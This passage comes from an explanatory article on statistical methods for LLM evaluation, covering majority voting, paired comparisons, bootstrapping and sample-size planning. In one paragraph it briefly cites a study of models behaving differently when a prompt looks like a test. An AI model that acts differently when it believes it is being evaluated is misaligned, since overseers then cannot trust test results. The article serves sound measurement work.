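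The upper and lower limits on majority-vote accuracy are never more than 12.5 points apart for three trials, but they can be much farther apart for very large numbers of trials. With the values of μ and ν from the mixed test, the accuracy approached as the number of trials grows could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. When wrong trials can give different answers, the lower limits still apply to a plurality vote, but the upper limits don't.

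### Testing the rule on new scenarios

Liu tested these limits in the Llama and Phi experiments described earlier, where voting had more room to improve accuracy. Liu had chosen both settings using separate development data. Each model ran twice on 6,144 scenarios and a third time on a subset of 1,024, chosen before the results were known.

| | Llama, long question pairs | Phi, varied wording |
|---|---|---|
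| Both trials wrong | 966 | 709 |
| Exactly one correct | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Both correct | 2,868 | 3,665 |
| Exactly one correct, divided by both wrong | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Possible gain from three votes, ignoring sampling error, points | 1.7 to 8.0 | 1.6 to 8.8 |
| Assured gain, allowing for sampling error, points | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gain observed with the third trial, points | 3.22 | 4.65 |

To allow for sampling error, Liu found all pairs of μ and ν reasonably consistent with the data and took the smallest gain that any of them permitted. The two assured gains hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. They are far below the observed gains because they allow for both an unlucky sample and the least favourable distribution of q. The third-trial check was not fully independent, since it reused the first two trials on those 1,024 scenarios.

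The rule is often inconclusive. When Qwen3-14B answered 496 school mathematics problems, the first two trials were both wrong on 32 problems and split on 23, so the ratio of split to both-wrong problems was only 0.7. After allowing for sampling error, three-vote accuracy could be anywhere from 86.9% to 96.1%, which is a range that includes the single-trial score. Across all nine trials, three-vote accuracy was 0.42 percentage points higher than single-trial accuracy.

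The limits also fail if the trials aren't independent. Liu demonstrated this by deliberately repeating stored answers on 128 problems. The first two trials then always agreed, so the calculation implied that voting couldn't change the score. When the vote included more of the recorded answers, accuracy differed from the calculated value by up to 0.78 points.

### A range for the gap between the two scores

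Majority-vote accuracy and mean trial accuracy come from the same scenarios, so their errors partly cancel when a tester subtracts one from the other. The range for the gap should therefore come from the difference on each scenario:

dᵢ = vote score on scenario i − share of correct trials on scenario i

The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. In the twenty-scenario example, the difference for a vote of five is 0.2 on four scenarios (1 − 0.8), −0.4 on four others (0 − 0.4) and zero on the remaining twelve. The gap is −4 points and the standard error is 4.5 points, so the 95% range is about −13 to +5. The data don't show whether a vote of five would raise or lower the model's accuracy on scenarios of this kind.

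Treating the two scores as coming from separate tests would give −4 ± 26 points, a range almost three times as wide. For the three-vote score averaged over subsets, the gap is +2 points, with a range of about ±4.4. This range is narrower partly because averaging removes some trial noise and partly because a vote of three differs less from a single trial.

Liu used this paired calculation for the third-trial check. It can be misleading when there are only a few mixed scenarios. If there are none, the range has zero width, as Gemini's did in the contract-reading tests.

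### Why a bootstrap must keep each scenario whole

The bootstrap can give ranges for both scores and the gap between them at once. The tester repeatedly resamples whole scenarios, each with all its trials, and recalculates both scores and the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity form its range.

Resampling the 100 trials individually would repeat the error of treating them as independent and break up the groups needed for a majority vote. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, avoids that error by resampling whole prompts.

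Redrawing the trials within each chosen scenario may seem more thorough, but it counts trial noise twice. The job-search company Indeed compared several methods in a simulation of a classifier with a true single-call accuracy of 70%. Each simulated test had 200 inputs with five runs on each:

| Bootstrap method | 95% ranges that contain 70%, % | Average width, points |
|---|---|---|
| Draw whole inputs with all their runs | 95.2 | 5.9 |
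| Draw inputs, then redraw the runs within each | 98.9 | 7.8 |
| Draw inputs, then use one random run from each | 100 | 12.7 |
| Replace each input's runs with their most common answer, then draw inputs | 0 | 8.9 |

The last method never captured 70% because it estimates the accuracy of a five-run vote, which was higher. Because the simulated inputs differed little in difficulty, voting helped more and the methods differed more than on most real tests.

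Redrawing trials within scenarios also shifts the vote score. In the twenty-scenario example, a redraw from a scenario with two correct trials out of five produces a correct majority 31.7% of the time, although the original vote was wrong. The redrawn scores therefore centre on 75%, while the original score is 70%. Redrawing whole scenarios instead keeps the centre at 70%.

Even a correct bootstrap can be unreliable with only 20 items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 answers to each. In one comparison of how often models complied with harmful requests, the standard calculation gave a 2.5% probability that so large an effect would arise by chance, while a bootstrap of whole items gave 18%. Harmful answers were so rare in some redraws that the estimated standard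 error became unstable, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the redraws.

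## Comparing two models whose scores are close

If one model scores 74% on a test and another scores 70%, noise in both scores adds to the uncertainty of the four-point gap. That uncertainty also depends on whether the models succeed and fail on the same scenarios, which their separate confidence intervals don't show.

### A range for the difference

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 scenarios once each, and that A gets 70 right and B gets 66. Many patterns of results fit these totals, for example:

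| | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | A's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 6 | 2 | 64 | 28 | 4 ± 5.5 |
| Dissimilar models | 20 | 16 | 50 | 14 | 4 ± 11.8 |

The lead is the same in both cases, but it is twice as uncertain for the dissimilar models. The range comes from the same calculation as the gap between one model's two scores, except that dᵢ is now A's score on scenario i minus B's. With one trial each, dᵢ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. With several trials, each model's score on a scenario is its share of correct trials. The average difference, d̄, is the gap between the two mean trial accuracies, and its standard error is

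SE(A − B) = √[Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

Miller recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same scenarios. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the calculation cannot be done from the two average scores alone, so testers need to keep the results for each scenario.

Treating the two scores as results from separate tests would give a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 6.6 points here, and a range of 4 ± 13. Pairing subtracts the part that the models share:

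SE(A − B)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

where r is the correlation between the models' scores across scenarios. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and narrows the range by 29%.

Trial noise weakens this correlation, because random variation in one model's trials is independent of the other's. Averaging several trials removes some of the noise and so makes pairing more effective. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. With single trials and no pairing, the gap must reach 11 points before its 95% range excludes zero. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

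Repeated trials can therefore matter more when comparing models than when estimating one model's score. In the same study of more than 100,000 model pairs, trial noise was usually larger than scenario-selection noise once the scores were paired. For a single model on recent programming problems, however, Zhou and colleagues found little trial noise to remove.

Readers who have only the published scores can use a rule of thumb from the all-pairs study. On most of its tests, the paired standard error for single trials was close to √(a(1 − a)/n), the ordinary standard error of one model with accuracy a on n scenarios. For two models near 80% on 500 scenarios, this is 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be noise.

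### Why overlapping ranges settle little

Checking whether two models' 95% ranges overlap, as many readers do, misses many real differences. If both scores have a standard error of s, the ranges stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. But a gap of 2.77s is enough for 95% confidence if the scores are uncorrelated, and 1.96s is enough if their correlation is 0.5. With that correlation, two equally good models would produce non-overlapping ranges about once in 11,000 tests, instead of the intended once in 20.

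Ranges that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference between two models chosen in advance, because the standard error of the difference is never larger than the sum of the two models' standard errors. If the claim is about new scenarios, both ranges must allow for the choice of scenarios.

Checking whether model B's score lies inside model A's range is too lenient when the scores are uncorrelated, because it ignores the noise in B's score. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave ranges of about ±7 points on HumanEval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that, by the report's unpaired method, two models' scores would have to differ by √2 times as much, or about 10 points, to be told apart, and many of the published gaps were smaller.

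A single error bar for each model cannot suit every comparison. If two versions of one model have nearly identical results on every scenario, a small gap between them can be meaningful, while the same gap between either version and an unrelated model may be noise.

Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and made paired comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. They could not tell the two models apart at the 95% level in 12 of the 15 pairs, including both pairs among the top three. For all but one model, the 95% range for its rank covered two to four positions.

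### Why the top score is usually too high

A model can score highest because it is accurate, lucky, or both. The top-scoring model was therefore probably luckier than the others, and its score tends to exceed its true accuracy.

Suppose ten models with the same true accuracy take a twenty-scenario test. Each score has a standard error of 7.7 points, as in the earlier example, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will on average be about 8 points above its true accuracy and about 3 points above the runner-up's score.

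Testing every pair of models creates the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which four equally good models answered 400 scenarios. The six pairwise tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 repetitions. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced the 19% to 4%.

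Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three did after the correction. One of those three, with a gap of 3.8 points, narrowly missed the cutoff when he used another reasonable statistical model, so the ranking of that pair is not secure.

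The same bias arises when testers select among trials, prompts or versions of one model. In the C++ study by Mishra and colleagues, the best configuration solved an average of 11.75 of 26 tasks on its first attempt, and the next best solved 11.25. The 11.75 average came from four selected trials, and six of the tasks had also appeared in the model's training. The 95% ranges, 8 to 15.5 and 7.5 to 15, account for noise from the choice of tasks but not for the selection of trials.

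Prompt wording can also change which model scores higher. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on three tests, using many prompts with the same meaning. The models' scores overlapped so much that a tester could often have picked a wording to support a preferred ranking.

A tester can remove the winner's luck from its score by running the winner and its closest rivals on new scenarios and reporting only those results. Rerunning the original scenarios removes only the luck in the trials, so a model that won because those scenarios happened to suit it would keep that advantage.

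### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before running a test, a tester can calculate how large a difference it could reliably find. Miller's formula is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]

Here ω² is the variance across scenarios of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. σ_A² and σ_B² are the averages of q(1 − q) for each model, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per scenario. The square root is the standard error of the difference.

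An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors for its 95% range to exclude zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, would be detected 80% of the time.

In Miller's example, each model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ² is 1/6 for both, and ω² is 1/9. With 198 scenarios, he calculates that the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one trial each and 7.5 with ten. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 when rounded to the nearest tenth.)

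Miller says that the value of 1/9 comes from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success probabilities. That correlation in fact gives 1/12, and 1/9 matches a correlation of one third. The correction makes the detectable differences slightly smaller:

| Scenarios | Trials on each | Detectable difference at ω² = 1/9, points | At ω² = 1/12, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| 198 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
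| 20 | 5 | 26 | 24 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 21 | 18 |

Under these assumptions, a four-point lead on a test with 20 scenarios and five trials each therefore doesn't establish which model is better. If one model really were four points better, the difference would be significant in only about 7% of tests, and the weaker model would score higher in about a third. Even if the claim concerned only those 20 scenarios, so that ω² dropped out of the formula, the smallest detectable difference would be 16 points.

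Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 scenarios, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The figure of 969 assumes no trial noise. With one trial per scenario and the σ² values above, the same formula gives nearly 3,900.

### More scenarios or more trials

A tester with a fixed number of calls per model, T, must divide them between scenarios and repeated trials. If there are K trials on each scenario, there are T/K scenarios, and the variance of the difference becomes

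(Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²) / T

Only the first term grows with K, so one trial per scenario is again best if new scenarios require no extra resources. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for comparing models by the probabilities they assign to responses.

With 100 calls per model and Miller's values, including ω² = 1/9, the choices are:

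| Scenarios | Trials on each | Smallest detectable difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 19 |
| 50 | 2 | 21 |
| 20 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 34 |

A test that runs 100 scenarios once each can detect a smaller difference between two models than a test with 20 scenarios, which cannot detect a difference under 21 points even with unlimited trials.

New scenarios usually cost something to add. In the coding data of Zhou and colleagues, repeating trials became worthwhile when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial. The exact number of repeats mattered little. Suppose five trials per problem are best at a given problem cost. If problems cost ten times as much, using five would widen the range by only 1.3% compared with the best choice, and if they cost a tenth as much, by 9%. These figures are for one model's score. When two models are compared, both can use the same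 new scenario, which spreads its cost, but pairing makes trial noise a larger share of the total noise.

Sometimes there are no more scenarios to add. The AIME contest has only 30 problems a year, so a tester who wants a more precise score for one year's contest has to repeat them. Repeats are also necessary to measure something other than mean trial accuracy. A majority vote over five trials requires at least five trials on each scenario, and one trial can't show how often a model contradicts itself.

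### Dividing calls to measure self-consistency

Nowak's *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* works out how to divide the calls in that last case. For a prompt with two possible answers, it defines the self-consistency error as the chance that a new answer differs from the model's more common answer. If the model gives one answer with probability p, the error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The obvious estimate of this error is the less common answer's share of the recorded answers.

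With few repeats, this estimate is too low. If both answers are equally likely, the true error is 50%. Two calls agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and disagree half the time, giving 50%. The estimate therefore averages 25%, and testing more prompts of this kind would make it more precise without correcting it.

Nowak proves that with m prompts and n calls on each, the average squared error of the estimate is at most

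1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term reflects the choice of prompts, the second the bias from too few repeats, and the third the remaining trial noise. For a total of B calls, the limit is lowest at

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

For 100 calls, this means about 6 prompts with 16 calls each, and for 10,000 calls, about 63 prompts with 160 calls each. The formula is designed for the worst case, in which the two answers are equally likely on every prompt. If a model nearly always gives the same answer each time it gets a prompt, the bias is small and more of the calls can go to new prompts.

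The number of trials can vary by question. *PETS* (2026) aims to reproduce the majority answers that unlimited trials would give by dividing trials unevenly among questions. This takes substantially fewer trials than an equal division to fully match the result of using the whole budget.

### A Bayesian score and the trials needed for a stable ranking

The score that Hariri and colleagues recommend in *Don't Pass@k* is Bayesian. Like the Beta ranges described earlier, it starts by treating every success probability as equally likely. After c correct trials out of K, the estimate for a scenario is (c + 1)/(K + 2). The model's score is the average of these values over all scenarios, which simplifies to

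1/(K + 2) + [K/(K + 2)] × mean trial accuracy

This ranks models in the same order as mean trial accuracy, because 1/(K + 2) and K/(K + 2) are the same for every model and the second is positive.

The proof requires the same number of trials for every model. The Bayesian score pulls each result towards 50%, more strongly when there are fewer trials. A model with a mean of 74% over five trials per scenario scores 67.1%, while a model with a mean of 72% over 50 trials scores 71.2%, which reverses their order.

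The method also gives a range, called a credible interval. For the twenty-scenario example, it is 67.1% ± 6.3 points, which excludes the observed mean of 74%. With only five trials per scenario, the starting assumption strongly influences the many scenarios where every trial was right. With 80 trials per scenario, as in the study's experiments, a mean of 74% would give a score of 73.4%.

More importantly, the interval treats the scenarios as fixed. Its variance formula has no term for the choice of scenarios, so its width shrinks towards zero as trials are added, which would not happen with a range for new scenarios.

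Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. In their own rankings, they use a less strict rule and separate neighbouring models when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors of the difference. For a single comparison, that threshold corresponds to 95% confidence that the leader is really ahead on those scenarios.

The experiment with 11 models used contests of 30 problems each. The researchers redrew the trials 100,000 times and recorded how many trials each ranking needed to reach the order given by all 80 trials and stay there. The averages given earlier, 27 trials for mean trial accuracy and 48 for pass@k, were for the BrUMO 2025 contest. On HMMT 2025, the averages were 44 and about 70. On AIME 2025, the ranking by mean trial accuracy did not always settle within 80 trials.

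The number of trials needed to rank models depends heavily on which models are being compared. For sets of five models on AIME 2025, the average ranged from under 2 trials to 79. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 trials on each of 30 problems ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 trials.

A ranking is stable in this sense if it would come out the same were the models to answer the same 30 problems again, but it may not hold for other problems. For example, gpt-oss-20b at high effort ranked third of 20 models on AIME 2025 but eleventh on BrUMO 2025. Under Miller's assumptions, even unlimited trials on 30 problems could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 17 points across problems of the same kind, far more than the 1.3 points in the simulation.

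### When one model leads on single trials and the other on votes

Suppose model A is the model from the twenty-scenario example, and model B answers the same scenarios five times each.

| Scenarios | A's correct trials, out of 5 | B's correct trials, out of 5 | A's vote | B's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | right | right |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | right | right |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | right | right |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | wrong | right |
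| 2 | 2 | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| **20** | **74 of 100** | **70 of 100** | **14 of 20** | **16 of 20** |

Model A scores four points higher than model B on mean trial accuracy but ten points lower on majority-vote accuracy. The rankings of the Grok 3 models and of two of Liu's settings also reversed between the two measures.

For mean trial accuracy, the difference between A and B is +0.4 on five scenarios, −0.6 on two and zero on the other thirteen. The standard error is 6.3 points, so the 95% range for A's lead is about −8 to +16, which includes zero. Treating the two models' scores as independent would give a much wider range, −16 to +24, because it ignores their correlation of 0.64.

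B's lead in the vote comes from two scenarios. If the models were equally good at five-vote decisions, each scenario that only one of them got right would be as likely to favour A as B. Two such scenarios would both favour the same model half the time, so they are almost no evidence that B is better. A significant difference at the 5% level would require at least six, all favouring the same model.

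The results give some evidence that voting helps B more than A. Voting lowered A's score by 4 points and raised B's by 10, a difference of 14 points with a 95% range of about 5 to 23. The difference comes from the seven scenarios where voting affected the models differently, and all seven favoured B. If each scenario were equally likely to favour either model, all seven would favour the same one in only 1 test in 64. A tester who noticed this pattern only after seeing the results should check it on new scenarios.

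Model A is the better guess for a product that calls the model once, and model B is the better guess for one that takes a majority vote of five answers. Neither choice has strong support, so a large difference in price or speed could reasonably decide between them.

The same data can help plan a larger test. If A's true lead on single calls is four points and the noise stays the same, an 80% chance of detecting that lead requires about 380 scenarios with five trials each, or 1,900 calls per model. With one trial per scenario, it requires about 1,350 scenarios, or 1,350 calls per model. The one-trial design uses fewer calls but would provide no information about B's advantage in a vote of five.
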